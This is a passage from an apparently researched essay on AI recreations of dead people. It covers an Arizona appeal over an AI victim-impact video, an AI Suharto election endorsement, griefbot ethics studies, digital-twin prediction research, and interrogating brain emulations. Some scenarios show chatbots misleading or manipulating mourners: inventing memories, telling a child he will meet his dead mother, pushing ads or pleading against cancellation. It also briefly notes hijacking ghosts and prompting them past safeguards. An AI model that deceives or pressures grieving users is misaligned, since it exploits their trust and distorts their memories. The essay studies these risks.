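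Lang then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years for manslaughter. That is Arizona's presumptive term, which a judge can raise for aggravating factors or lower for mitigating ones. The range runs from seven to 21 years, but prosecutors had alleged no aggravating factors, so Lang could not go higher. The defense had asked for seven years and the prosecution for nine, according to Bot Mutiny and to PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025). A local television report cited in ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* put the sentence one year above the prosecution's request, which would make the request nine and a half. Lang remarked that his sentence was "more than the State asked for."

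That was true of the manslaughter count but not of the total. Horcasitas had also pleaded guilty to endangerment, for which Lang gave him a little over two years. Prosecutors wanted him to serve the sentences one after the other, but Lang let him serve them at the same time. By Lamm's own account, Horcasitas would therefore spend less time in prison than the state had requested.

### Why the appeals court vacated the sentence

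Lamm filed a notice of appeal the same day. Horcasitas argued that the recreation violated his right to due process by giving invented statements "undue emotional weight" and making them seem authoritative and authentic.

The state and Pelkey's family argued in separate briefs in May 2026 that the video was clearly credited to Wales and no different from any other video at a sentencing, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). The state also argued that the video was reliable because Wales had been close to her brother, the script reflected what she believed he would have said, and it was consistent with something Pelkey had written, which his brother read out in court. These were reasonable points, because rules of evidence are looser at sentencing than at trial, no jury saw the video, and nobody disputes that Wales could have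 told the court herself that her brother was a forgiving man.

On September 30, 2026, a three-judge panel upheld the conviction, vacated the manslaughter sentence and ordered a new sentencing. The panel noted that no Arizona case had dealt with an AI depiction of a victim in an impact statement. The nearest precedent was *State v. Rose*, a 2013 case in which the Arizona Supreme Court thought that photographs of a murdered police officer's children at his grave came close to being unfairly prejudicial. The panel wrote that the AI video "crossed that line" because the photographs captured a real moment, while the video "does not reflect actual events" (quoted in Gault, 2026, *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*).

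The state had defended the video as a good guess about what Pelkey would have said, but the judges objected mainly to presenting a guess as his own speech. They wrote that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what a family believes and what the victim thought. If Wales says that her brother would have wanted to be friends with Horcasitas, the judge can consider how well she knew him and whether she might be idealising him. Those doubts are harder to keep in mind when Pelkey's face and voice deliver the same thought. The panel did not think the opening announcement solved this, since the figure went on to call the video a true representation of him. "No disclaimer could cure that error," the judges wrote. They did not object to the genuine footage. Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, also describes the defect as one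 of attribution.

Because Lamm had not objected at the hearing, Horcasitas also had to show fundamental error, a mistake serious enough to deprive him of a fair proceeding. The judges admitted that they could not tell from the record exactly how the video had affected the sentence. But they concluded from Lang's praise that it had certainly "played a role", and they held that this had made the sentencing "fundamentally unfair".

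This is the most debatable part of the ruling. Lang could have been moved by the video and still have chosen the standard term because of the crime, the ten speakers and the letters. Wales told Gault that Lang spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, although Bot Mutiny points out that the opinion quotes several references to it. But judges rarely explain how many months each consideration added, so a defendant who had to prove that could almost never win, however improper the material. Even without that requirement, a defendant may have little chance if the judge doesn't comment on the material. Horcasitas won largely because Lang had said how much he liked the video.

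In early October the new sentencing still had no date. If the ruling stands, Lang will conduct it and will have to disregard the video, which he has already watched and admired. He could impose ten and a half years again. Wales plans to read the script herself. "Chris's sentiment does not change," she told Gault. "The delivery method will." This probably meets the court's objection, provided she presents the words as her own, because everyone in the room will know the opinion is hers.

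### How a message of forgiveness could lengthen a sentence

Horcasitas complains about the video even though his victim all but forgave him in it. Lamm explains the complaint by pointing to the sentencing rules. Lang found three mitigating factors and no aggravating ones; Lamm mentions his client's remorse and clean record. These findings would normally favour less than the presumptive term, so Lamm concludes that Lang must have used the impact statement as an aggravating factor, which the law did not allow. That doesn't quite follow, since a judge may also decide that the mitigating factors are too weak to justify a shorter term.

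The emotional explanation is simpler. Wales wanted to humanise her brother, as she told KYMA's *Arizona Court of Appeals orders resentencing in road-rage case* (2026), and has said she hoped to sway the judge. A generous victim is easier to grieve for than a vengeful one, so words that recommend mercy can make the killing seem worse, and more so the more likeable the figure is. Nobody has shown that the video affected Lang this way, but because it could, a court could not make such videos safe by checking their scripts for vengeful demands.

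The lawyers Martinson interviewed mostly had that sort of check in mind. Jennifer Sellitti, New Jersey's chief public defender, worried that a family might have its AI figure ask for a harsh sentence. Victims' advocates agreed that a video would be improper if it were gory or narrated a crime nobody witnessed. The Pelkey video did none of these things. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, would require families to show the video to the court and the other side beforehand. That would have given Lamm time to prepare an objection, but the video would still have shown Wales's brother saying words she wrote.

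No one can confirm that Wales guessed correctly. After the video ended, another brother, John, hugged her and told her it was what Chris would have said. Sellitti doubts that relatives can know this, because violence changes people. She notes that some lifelong supporters of the death penalty turned against it after a loved one was murdered. Pelkey's faith in forgiveness dated from before Horcasitas shot him. Sellitti would have preferred the figure to read something Pelkey had written, though the performance would still have been invented. Melanie Foote of Kentucky's public defender agency warns that AI can add a tone of voice or a facial expression that the dead person never used.

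The video most clearly put Horcasitas at risk, since a program that feels nothing may have lengthened his prison sentence. Foote also worries about Pelkey, and suggests that using a crime victim's likeness without consent could victimise that person again. This is possible only if events after a person's death can harm them, as Feinberg argued and Epicurus denied. If they can, Wales's care in writing the script reduced the wrong but did not remove it, because Pelkey never authorised her to speak as him.

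Gattuso sees little difference between the video and a slideshow of family photographs, and Renée Williams, who heads the National Center for Victims of Crime, stresses that impact statements are meant to help families heal. The video seems to have helped this family. Wales's 14-year-old son thanked her and said he had needed to hear from his uncle one last time. But his mother could have played him the same video at home, or in the courtroom after Lang had passed sentence. The family needed to show it before sentencing only if they wanted it to influence the outcome.

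Wales expects courts to accept such videos eventually, and told Gault that they took about 15 years and some five landmark cases to accept photography. The comparison supports her on the genuine footage, which the panel allowed, because a photograph can be evidence when it records something that was in front of the camera. Better software would make the invented speech more lifelike, but the words still wouldn't be Pelkey's, and on the panel's reasoning the added realism would make the problem worse.

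### An endorsement from a dead president

No appeals court can correct a mistake by voters. In January 2024, a month before Indonesia's general election, Erwin Aksa, a deputy chairman of the Golkar party, posted an AI video in which a recreated Suharto urged people to vote for the party's candidates. Suharto, who died in 2008, had ruled the country as an authoritarian president for three decades with Golkar's support. Divon and Pentzold's term "sociopoliticization" applies to both this video and Pelkey's, because each uses a dead man to advance a cause.

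Aksa, like Wales, said that his video was made with AI. CNN reported that it had more than 4.7 million views on X. Suharto had led the movement the video showed him promoting, but he had never heard of many of its 2024 candidates, let alone endorsed them. Golkar won more seats than it had five years earlier, but nobody can tell whether the video contributed, because Indonesians voted by secret ballot and did not have to explain their choices. Lang had to give his reasons in public, with a defense lawyer present and a stenographer recording them, and even then three appeals judges could not determine precisely what effect the video had had.

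## Chatbots of the dead that sell to, pressure or mislead mourners

The AI Suharto addressed millions of voters, most of whom had never met him, but a griefbot usually talks in private to one person who loved the person it imitates. A company could use that attachment to sell products or to keep a customer who wants to leave. *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) illustrates how this might happen with three fictional services, each with a name, a slogan and a short story about a family that uses it. The two Cambridge researchers argued that companies could already build all three legally.

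### Three invented services

MaNana imitates dead grandmothers for company and entertainment. Bianca uploads text and voice messages from her grandmother Laura, who died seven years earlier. She can't afford the 50 euros a month, so she accepts a free version with advertising. The bot reproduces Laura's accent and even her typing mistakes, and Bianca is impressed until the ad-free trial ends. Then, while she is cooking carbonara from Laura's recipe, the bot advises her to order a portion from a delivery service, which Laura would never have suggested. Bianca feels she has disrespected her grandmother's memory and wants to say a proper goodbye, but MaNana lets her delete only her own account, not the bot.

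The researchers concentrate on the harm to Laura, who died before such services were widely known and so could not agree to one. They appeal to her dignity, though they admit that some critics find the concept too vague to be useful. Bianca was also at risk, even though she had accepted the advertisements. She was lucky that this one was so out of character. If the bot had recommended a brand of cheese for the carbonara, she might have bought it because she trusted her grandmother.

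Öhman and Floridi would ban services from recreating users' relatives and friends. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska think a ban is unworkable, partly because a company can't easily check what a dead person agreed to. They would have the service ask Bianca, as she builds the bot, whether Laura ever told her how she wanted to be remembered. They would also have the company retire the bot on request or after long disuse, perhaps with a "digital funeral", as Hollanek puts it in a University of Cambridge statement. The statement also recommends designs that prevent advertising. Preventing advertising would probably protect Laura better than the questions, which are easy to click past, but Bianca could not have afforded the service without ads.

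In the second story, Anna is dying of a rare illness, and she and her husband, John, want to soften the loss for their son, Sam. Nobody in the story wants to exploit anyone. Anna uploads her messages, videos and recordings to Paren't, an app for bereaved children, and corrects the bot's answers herself. After the funeral, John tells eight-year-old Sam that he can chat with his mother whenever he likes. When Sam mentions her in the past tense, the bot corrects him: "Mom will always be there for you." Later it starts describing how they will soon meet in person. John doesn't notice that his son is confused.

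Anna's consent does not protect Sam, who is the victim. A program built to sound like a loving mother will produce a loving mother's reassurances, whether or not they are true. The researchers cite the psychologist Sherry Turkle, who found that children treat interactive toys as "alive enough" to befriend. But they concede that nobody knows how griefbots affect children, and in 2024 they knew of no company that marketed griefbots to children.

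For adults, they recommend clear warnings about the risks and what the software is. They don't think warnings are enough for children, so they would restrict griefbots to adults. The ethicist Nora Freya Lindemann had proposed regulating griefbots as medical devices, which they consider too restrictive, and too narrow because it would cover only bots meant to help with grief. Even with an age limit, John, who is an adult, could open the app for Sam on his own account.

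In the third story, Henry, a 67-year-old in palliative care, secretly builds a bot of himself with a service called Stay and names his adult children, Rebecca and Simon, as its users. Both receive a link a few days after his funeral. Simon ignores it and gets a barrage of reminders, including emails that the bot writes as his father. Rebecca finds the bot comforting at first, but daily conversations exhaust her, and she feels guilty about stopping because her father wanted this. When she asks Stay to deactivate the bot, the company refuses because Henry prepaid for 20 years and switching it off would breach his contract.

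Rebecca and Simon can't end the service because their father, Henry, made the agreement with the company and is now dead. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska propose a principle of mutual consent, under which the service would need agreement from the intended users as well as from the person it imitates. Henry could not then have surprised his children with the griefbot, and they could have refused it. The researchers also want users to be able to withdraw easily later, which would let Simon leave even if Rebecca wanted to continue. They would keep griefbots off social media and confine them to dedicated platforms that send no notifications elsewhere. The system in Meta's patent would break the social media rule because it comments from the dead user's own account.

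Most of these recommendations ask companies to give up income voluntarily. In the University of Helsinki's *Digital immortality*, Nowaczyk-Basińska suggests that the European Union treat the whole industry as a high-risk use of AI, which would require monitoring and safety standards but not impose an outright ban. In late 2025, Hollanek still called the industry largely unregulated in comments to Poland's PAP news agency (Polskie Radio, 2025).

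### Why mourners believe a griefbot

An imitation of Laura that tries to sell Bianca something starts with the trust Laura earned over 28 years, while a stranger would have to win Bianca's trust first. Such an imitation may not need much data. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people aged 22 to 50 to briefly describe someone they had lost, including the person's character and way of talking. A researcher fed the description to GPT-4, by then an old model, and passed its replies to the participant through a chat window. Each participant spent about 20 minutes with a version that spoke as the dead person and another 20 with a version that spoke about them in the third person.

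One man said the first version "felt like I was actually talking with my grandpa". Another participant was struck when the bot asked whether she was taking care of her own heart as well as everyone else's, and she wondered how it had thought to ask that. Many people would find the question apt, as they would a good horoscope, but she heard it from a bot speaking as someone who had known her.

Participants cared more about whether a reply sounded right than whether it was correct. One man stopped believing in the bot of his stepfather because of one greeting the stepfather would never have used, even though the bot had the stepfather's background right. Smithsonian Magazine's *Would you chat with an AI ghost of a deceased loved one?* mentions "champ" and "sweetie" as endearments that put people off. Tone is a poor way to detect false statements, because a bot with the right slang can get the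 facts wrong without arousing suspicion.

Reminding users that they are talking to software may not help much either. The third-person version introduced itself as a representative of the dead person, yet several participants immediately called it "grandma" or "grandpa". Warnings like those Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend can correct a false belief, but these participants all knew they were using a simulation. They wanted to talk to the dead person and used the version they had to do so.

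A voice probably adds to the effect. A marketing professor consulted for *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) says that a familiar voice lowers people's defenses. Grief lowers them further, because it can impair concentration and gives people a strong reason not to look too closely.

Finally, nobody is in a position to contradict the bot. Unlike a living woman, Laura can't object if her imitation misquotes her, and relatives who remember her differently may never see the conversation. From interviews in China, Li and Lan (2026, *Remember You*) learned that some mourners use griefbots precisely because they are private.

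### Memories that a chatbot may have invented

Li and Lan, of Fudan University in Shanghai, interviewed 26 people who had used a griefbot for one month to two years. They recruited participants on social media sites where people discuss digital mourning, and spoke to each for 40 minutes to an hour. Seventeen had used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and few had used a product made for mourners.

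A 29-year-old woman had built a bot of her maternal grandmother there. When she showed it an old photograph, it replied that the day had been very windy and that it had told her to wear her scarf, but "you wrapped it all around my neck instead". The woman could not remember this and asked the interviewers whether she had forgotten it or the bot had made it up. The bot had only the photograph and what she had told it, so it almost certainly invented the scene, but she could no longer ask her grandmother.

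Most distortions were less dramatic, and the users helped to produce them. The same woman gave her bot warm memories and left out family shame, so it could not disclose any. Another user corrected her bot whenever it didn't sound like her father, but was content to "gradually forget" his sternness. A third attributed memory lapses in the bot of his late uncle to old age, when they were software errors. A bot made from selected memories repeats them, and the user remembers those parts better and the rest less well. One woman said her chats had deepened her once vague memories of her grandmother.

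Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in "Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion", published in *Philosophy & Technology* on November 3, 2026, that a bot's false portrayals become part of how a mourner remembers the dead person and may eventually replace earlier memories. Ward calls this danger mnemonic distortion. According to the account of the argument in SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026), a language model may echo something that a dead woman wrote, guess at her opinion or invent an event, all in the same voice. Ward compares this to a biography of an author you know well, in which some passages are invented but unmarked. You accept the unfamiliar passages because the ones you recognize are accurate.

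Ward grants that human memory is unreliable. People reconstruct the past each time they recall it, and a brother's version of a family holiday can change his sister's memory of it. But the brother was there, and she can ask him how sure he is. She also knows when she is only imagining what her mother would have said, whereas a bot's reply seems to come from her mother. Some users want only to feel close to the dead person and don't care about information. Ward argues that they can still be misled because a bot, unlike a photograph, makes new claims about the person. A user who asks a simulated father about today's news comes away with a belief about what he would have thought.

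An earlier experiment shows that chatbots can plant false memories, at least in a laboratory. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a crime, then asked them questions about it, five of which were misleading. People who answered a generative chatbot's questions formed more than three times as many false memories as a control group, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered a survey. The chatbot misled them in 36.4% of their responses. A week later, they had just as many false memories.

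Those participants had watched a stranger's crime once, and the questions were designed to mislead them. Memories of a grandmother are older and richer, which might make them more robust, but a mourner also has more reason to welcome a pleasant addition. The scarf example comes from one woman, who was suspicious enough to ask. Nobody has measured how often griefbots create false memories.

Ward thinks the risk depends on design, and some existing services largely avoid it. HereAfter AI and StoryFile record people while they are alive and later play back the stored answer that best fits a question, according to *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots*. Such a system can't invent details such as a scarf, but it also can't discuss recent news or help someone whose relative died without recording anything. Developers could instead make generative griefbots label their guesses,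 but the labels would interrupt the sense of presence that Manning and colleagues' participants liked best, so companies have a commercial reason to leave them out.

The bot's mistakes currently give users some protection. Li and Lan found that an illogical answer or a wrong memory could break users' immersion and remind them that they were talking to a bot. As the software improves, users will get fewer of these reminders.

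### Fraud and sales pressure

Criminals already target the bereaved, but the best-documented methods don't involve imitating the dead. O'Connell's *'It's so disgusting': AI-powered scammers are scouring obituaries to target widows* describes fraudsters who use AI to search death notices for victims. One widow lost $7,000 after someone told her that her late husband had evaded taxes. The fraudsters needed only some facts about him and a plausible story. O'Connell reports that elder fraud losses totaled $7.7 billion in 2025, but that figure covers every kind of fraud against older people, so it doesn't show how much criminals take from mourners.

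*The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) notes that voice scams usually imitate living people, though it doesn't rule out similar tactics with the dead. In the case that Arshad reports, scammers imitated a woman's daughter and pretended to have kidnapped her. This trick works because the victim believes that her daughter is on the line and in danger. It is harder to use with the dead because a widow who gets a call from her dead husband knows at once that something is wrong.

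A criminal would do better to take over a griefbot that the widow already uses. She trusts it even though she knows it is artificial, so a request for money or a bank password might not surprise her. The safe word that Arshad's expert recommends to families would not help, because it is meant to expose impostors and she already knows the bot is an imitation. The criminal could also threaten to delete the bot or, if she thought it could feel, to torture it. As of late 2026, however, neither hijacked griefbots nor frauds using a dead relative's cloned voice are well documented.

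Evidence of sales pressure is just as thin. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* describes a hypothetical company that builds a bot of someone's grandfather without asking anyone, then offers it to the family for $9.99 a month. The bioethicist Craig Klugman compared this to an amusement park that photographs people on a ride and tries to sell them the picture at the exit. Services such as HereAfter AI charge subscriptions, which isn't manipulative in itself, but it would be manipulative if, for example, the bot pleaded with a daughter not to cancel. Li and Lan's interview questions covered whether cost had influenced people's choice of app and whether the bot ever contacted them first, but their published findings don't address either.

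This doesn't show that such pressure is rare. Companies don't appear to publish usage data. Reinboth (2024) reported that the researcher Anna Xygkou had so much trouble finding mourners to interview that she doubted many people used griefbots. The number of users has probably grown since. The people most affected by a persuasive bot may be the least likely to complain.

### Comfort and the right to choose it

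Users interviewed by researchers mostly speak well of griefbots. Manning and colleagues describe their participants as "largely positive", and all 16 would use the technology again, according to The Debrief. One woman said she was getting "the closure I needed so bad". Another thanked the bot for keeping her grandmother's promise to visit her after death.

Most of Li and Lan's interviewees also felt relief. A 24-year-old felt guilty because she had once thought her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. When she talked to the bot, it seemed to forgive her. "I know it is not real," she said, but she felt better. Another interviewee found her bot always willing to listen, whereas a friend had told her that what was done was done and she had to move on.

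Both studies have limits that favor good results. Manning and colleagues' participants used the bots for well under an hour, with one researcher present and another screening the replies, and only two had lost the person within the past year. Li and Lan point out that people recruited online may be unusually comfortable with new technology. They also required participants to have used a griefbot for at least a month, which excluded anyone who tried one, hated it and quit sooner. Neither study compared users with similar mourners who had no griefbot, so neither can show that the bots helped people recover. Undark reported that most users in Xygkou's earlier interviews stopped within a year and described the bot as a way through the worst of their grief. That counts against the fear that everyone becomes dependent, though the group was small.

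These users also knew what they were using, which supports the argument that informed adults should be free to choose a griefbot. People are already free to keep a dead husband's voicemail or pay a medium, and few would want an official to decide how a widow may grieve. A Character.AI user in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) compared the bots to an old habit of talking at graves and imagining the replies. But a company that runs a griefbot can put advertisements in its replies, which nobody can do with replies a mourner imagines.

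*Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity* reports that the philosopher Michael Cholbi thinks griefbots are unnecessary and even harmful, because photographs, videos and letters convey more vividly who the dead were. He may be right about memory, but many users want a reply. Manning says his participants came with an unanswered question or with news they were desperate to share, and a letter can't respond to either. An adult may reasonably prefer an invented reply to none, provided she knows it is invented. Ward's argument suggests that this condition is hard to meet, because a user can know she is talking to software and still be unable to tell which of its statements about her mother are true.

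Letting people choose also protects only those who make the choice. Sam was too young to choose, and Simon tried to refuse. Even adults may misjudge their own risk. Manning and colleagues found that people who worried about dependence mostly worried that someone else would become dependent. One woman found her own conversation cathartic but feared that her brother could become addicted, because "no answer would ever be enough" for him. If mourners generally think that other people are more vulnerable than they are, some will feel reassured by a warning on the sign-up page that was meant to stop them.

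## Questioning a copy for secrets and predictions

Anyone who questions a reconstruction for information needs correct answers, while a mourner may be content with answers that sound right. A thief might want a password that only the dead person knew. A political campaign might want to predict how the person, or people like them, would vote. A blackmailer might care only about the living people whose secrets are in the dead person's messages. Researchers have mostly tested prediction, using living people, who can supply the right answers for comparison.

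### Predicting answers and choices

Intelligence agencies already want such predictions. The CIA spent about two years building a tool that lets its analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, according to The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025). Those leaders were alive, but analysts could build a virtual version of a dead leader from that leader's records.

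The best-known experiment began at Stanford. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. They then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer questions as that person would. In their first results, the simulations were 85% accurate on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

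Because people don't always repeat their own answers, the researchers calculated that figure by dividing the simulations' accuracy by the participants' consistency when they retook the survey two weeks later. Simulations that knew only demographic facts, such as age and race, scored about 70% on the same scale. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the interview therefore added roughly 15 points.

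Park and colleagues have since repeated the work with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. They report that, given a person's interview and other survey answers, the model picked exactly the answer the person gave 72.8% of the time. Guessing the most common answer for everyone would have been right 59.3% of the time.

The simulations did worse at predicting how participants would play games in which they could share real money with a stranger or keep it. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations with the interviews and surveys missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, slightly worse than simulations with demographic facts alone (0.27) and no better than assuming that everyone plays like the average person (0.28). The model had learned what people say about themselves, but this didn't help it predict what they would do with their money. Someone who wants to know whether a dead official would have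 taken a bribe needs a prediction of what the official would have done.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested "digital twins", their term for language models that imitate particular people, more broadly. They built each twin from a person's answers to more than 500 questions, then asked both the people and the twins new questions in 19 studies, on subjects from sharing news articles to hiring by algorithm. They scored each twin by how close its answers were to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by a sixth of the range and scores 0.833.

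| What the simulation had to go on | Identical answers, General Social Survey | Closeness score, 19 new studies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 35% | 0.629 |
| The model's general knowledge | – | 0.734 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.746 |
| The fullest personal record | 72.8% | 0.748 |
| The person's own memory, two weeks later | 79.5% | – |

The twins' average score was 0.748, but random answers score 0.629, and 500 personal answers added almost nothing to 14 demographic facts. The personal answers helped more with ranking people. The correlation between twins and humans, which would be 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one unrelated to the real order, averaged 0.20, compared with 0.145 with demographic facts alone. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Their twins' ratings might be 3 and 5, which are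 both wrong but in the right order.

The twins did worse on political questions and on questions where people feel pressure to give a respectable answer. They were less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes, and most accurate for political moderates. They also correctly answered factual questions that their humans got wrong, so someone trying to find out what a dead man knew could credit him with knowledge that came from the model.

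The two teams disagree about whether such simulations capture individuals. Peng's twins resembled a model with no personal information more than they resembled their humans. Park's newer simulations, tested for the same fault, matched the person 73% of the time and a generic simulation 64% of the time. A better language model may explain some of the difference, although Peng's team also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and got modest results. The questions also differed. The General Social Survey asks about familiar subjects such as religion and family, whereas many of Peng's studies were new. An imitation of a dead person would often face new questions too.

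Predicting how people similar to the dead person would behave doesn't require a copy of anyone. For example, a campaign that wants to know how retired farmers lean has no reason to reconstruct one. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that uses no interviews or individual records and can run on a laptop. On opinion surveys, it correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time.

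### People known only from scattered traces

Few people who have died had completed a two-hour interview or answered 500 questions for researchers. Most left posts and messages written for other purposes. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four language models people's Facebook posts and asked them to complete a 60-question personality test as each person. Including the posts did not consistently make the answers more accurate, and adding more text did not reliably help. The models were most accurate for people near the average and tended to portray unusual people as closer to average than they were.

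Those models are several years old, and newer ones may infer more from the same posts. But a better model can't find opinions that the posts never touch on. When Park's team randomly deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy on the General Social Survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The two results suggest that a few pages on the relevant subjects are more useful for prediction than years of posts about other things.

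Private messages are a richer source. For *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built several imitations of a volunteer from ten years of the volunteer's private messages. They asked seven of the volunteer's friends and five strangers to rank the real and imitated replies by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. The friends ranked the real replies first most often, but the strangers, who had read only a short profile, ranked one of the imitations above the real person.

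The people with the strongest motive to question a reconstruction, such as detectives, thieves and intelligence analysts, often never met the dead person and so are the least able to judge it. Its tone is no better a guide for them than for mourners. Guo and colleagues found that further training on a person's messages mainly improved the style of casual chat, while looking up old messages did more to improve the reconstruction's opinions.

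### Facts that left no trace

Suppose a woman hid her savings and told nobody where. A reconstruction made from the records she left could find the answer if it is written down, infer it from other facts, or guess. Park's team found that their interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

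Inference can expose many secrets, but only those connected to something that survives. If a woman buried money in her garden, a receipt for a spade and a photograph of a freshly dug flower bed might be enough to find it. But if she locked it in a safe and chose an eight-digit code at random, all 100 million possible codes would fit her surviving letters equally well, and better software could not identify the right one.

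The imitation may still produce a code, in her words and with her usual apology for her memory. A wrong code wastes a minute of the questioner's time, but a wrong name could do much more harm if the question was who helped her steal the money and the police or a criminal gang believe the answer.

Repeating a question doesn't show whether an imitation's answer is true. If an imitation of a woman names her brother as her accomplice in 400 of 500 conversations, the questioner has learned which guess the model makes most often, but the woman may have had no accomplice.

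If a fact is in the records, searching them directly will often work better than questioning a copy. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built an imitation of Wellyanto from 434,085 messages and had it chat with friends who had known him for between two and 13 years. The friends picked it over another friend pretending to be him in 7 of 10 rounds, and picked the real man over it in 13 of 20, though neither result is clearly different from chance. It copied his style, even overusing his emojis, but rarely used facts about his life. One friend recognised the real man because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The imitation was given the same exchange but did not follow up on it. It had been instructed to stay on topic and avoid details it couldn't verify, so another design might do better, but a questioner can search the messages for "New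 Orleans" without building an imitation.

### The living people in the records

Wellyanto sent only 38.9% of the messages in his archive. The rest came from other people, and he had corresponded with 2,949 of them over the years. A dead person's phone is likely to hold a similar mix, so whoever builds a reconstruction from it also gets secrets confided by friends, colleagues and former lovers who are still alive.

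Wellyanto and colleagues replaced names with codes, removed sensitive conversations by hand, had someone watch for leaks and destroyed the data afterwards, none of which a blackmailer would do. The researchers compare the problem to one raised by a plugin that OpenAI released in August 2026, which lets ChatGPT read and search a user's Apple Messages. Critics objected on behalf of the other people in those conversations, who get no notice and cannot refuse.

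Heirs have always been able to read old letters, and biographers depend on this, but an heir reading through a box of letters may never reach the one that matters. Software indexed Wellyanto's archive in about four hours. If he had left people's names in, a stranger could then have asked about anyone in the archive.

*Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) describes what could go wrong once "generative ghosts" are common. These are AI agents that represent a dead person, produce new material in character and may also act, for instance by earning money. A ghost could reveal a true secret or invent a false one, and either could ruin a reputation. Its maker can forbid it to mention a known affair, but it is harder to stop it from revealing a secret it infers. For example, a ghost could correctly work out from patterns in the data that a man was gay and tell the family he had hidden it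 from.

Identity thieves could also question a ghost for passwords, bank details, the location of valuables or material for blackmail, with either innocent-sounding questions or prompts meant to bypass its safeguards. Yet Morris and Brubaker also list helping relatives find passwords and belongings among the benefits. A ghost that tells a widow where the jewellery is will also tell anyone who successfully impersonates her. They suggest making separate ghosts for different audiences, each knowing only what is meant for that audience, and letting people review and delete sensitive data before it goes into a ghost. The only dependable way to protect a password is to leave it out of the ghost, and the widow can find it in a sealed envelope instead.

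A criminal who hijacks a ghost or griefbot could hold it to ransom, secretly change its behavior or take its place in the conversation, which Morris and Brubaker call puppetry. A daughter who thinks she is talking to her father's ghost may then reveal her own secrets. They propose an emergency override to disable a hijacked ghost. This would stop a ransom or open harassment, but would do little against puppetry until somebody noticed it.

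### Secrets in a preserved brain

A woman who never wrote down the code to her safe still had it in her memory. If someone preserved her brain well enough, a scan might capture the code, and a brain emulation might remember it.

Whether questioning a copy could reveal secrets or predictions depends on how brains store memories. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, 70.5% of whom agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections. The respondents did not agree on which physical features matter or at what scale, so nobody can yet say how detailed a scan would have to be.

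There is better evidence that long-term memories don't need continuous brain activity. *Structural brain preservation* points to operations in which surgeons cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, with no major effect on their long-term memories. Short-term memory probably does depend on that activity. A code that the woman had used for years might therefore survive in a preserved brain, while one she read a minute before she died probably would not. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* adds that worms have kept learned behavior after being frozen and thawed. But a worm has only about 300 neurons, nobody has independently repeated the experiment, and the worms were revived rather than scanned, so the result is weak evidence about scanning a dead brain.

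Most people's brains decay or burn soon after death. Their untold secrets are safe from this method, however good the scanners become.

### Interrogation by reset

A living prisoner has some defences. He learns from each session what his interrogators know and which tricks they use, and they can't make him forget their mistakes. He can try to hold out until the secret is worthless. If they hurt him too badly, he may die without revealing it.

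Someone who holds an emulation can save its state before the first question and restore that state after every failure. The restored emulation doesn't remember refusing, so it can't recognise tricks that have already been tried or gain confidence from having held out. It can't escape by dying either. The interrogator remembers every session and can use a detail from one to persuade the emulation in the next that he already knows the rest. He might also use the emulation's replies to train a model that is cheaper to run, and try his questions on that first.

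The interrogator also controls the copy's surroundings. *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* (2020), which considers whether our own world is simulated, argues that whoever physically possesses the computer can pause the simulation, read its contents and feed it different information, even if people inside it use quantum encryption. The computer's owner could also let simulated people believe they had escaped to a safe computer when they had only moved to another simulation. An interrogator could likewise stage an emulation's escape to a simulated wife and listen to what it tells her.

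An interrogator who can repeat a session many times can get a secret even with a poor method. Suppose each session has a 1% chance of success. The chance that 500 independent sessions all fail is 0.99^500, or about 0.0066, so the interrogator has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. He reaches an even chance after 69 sessions. If each session lasts an hour, 500 sessions take about three weeks with one copy at human speed, half an hour with one copy running 1,000 times faster, or one hour with 500 copies at human speed.

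The calculation assumes that the sessions are independent, which repetition alone doesn't ensure. If the software is deterministic, the same saved mind will always give the same reply to the same question, so the interrogator has to change his approach in ways that affect the reply. Some people might also never talk. Suppose that is true of half of all people, and that the other half have a 2% chance of talking in each session. The average chance for the first session is still 1%, but after 500 sessions the interrogator's chance of success is only about 50%, because more sessions don't help with people who would never talk.

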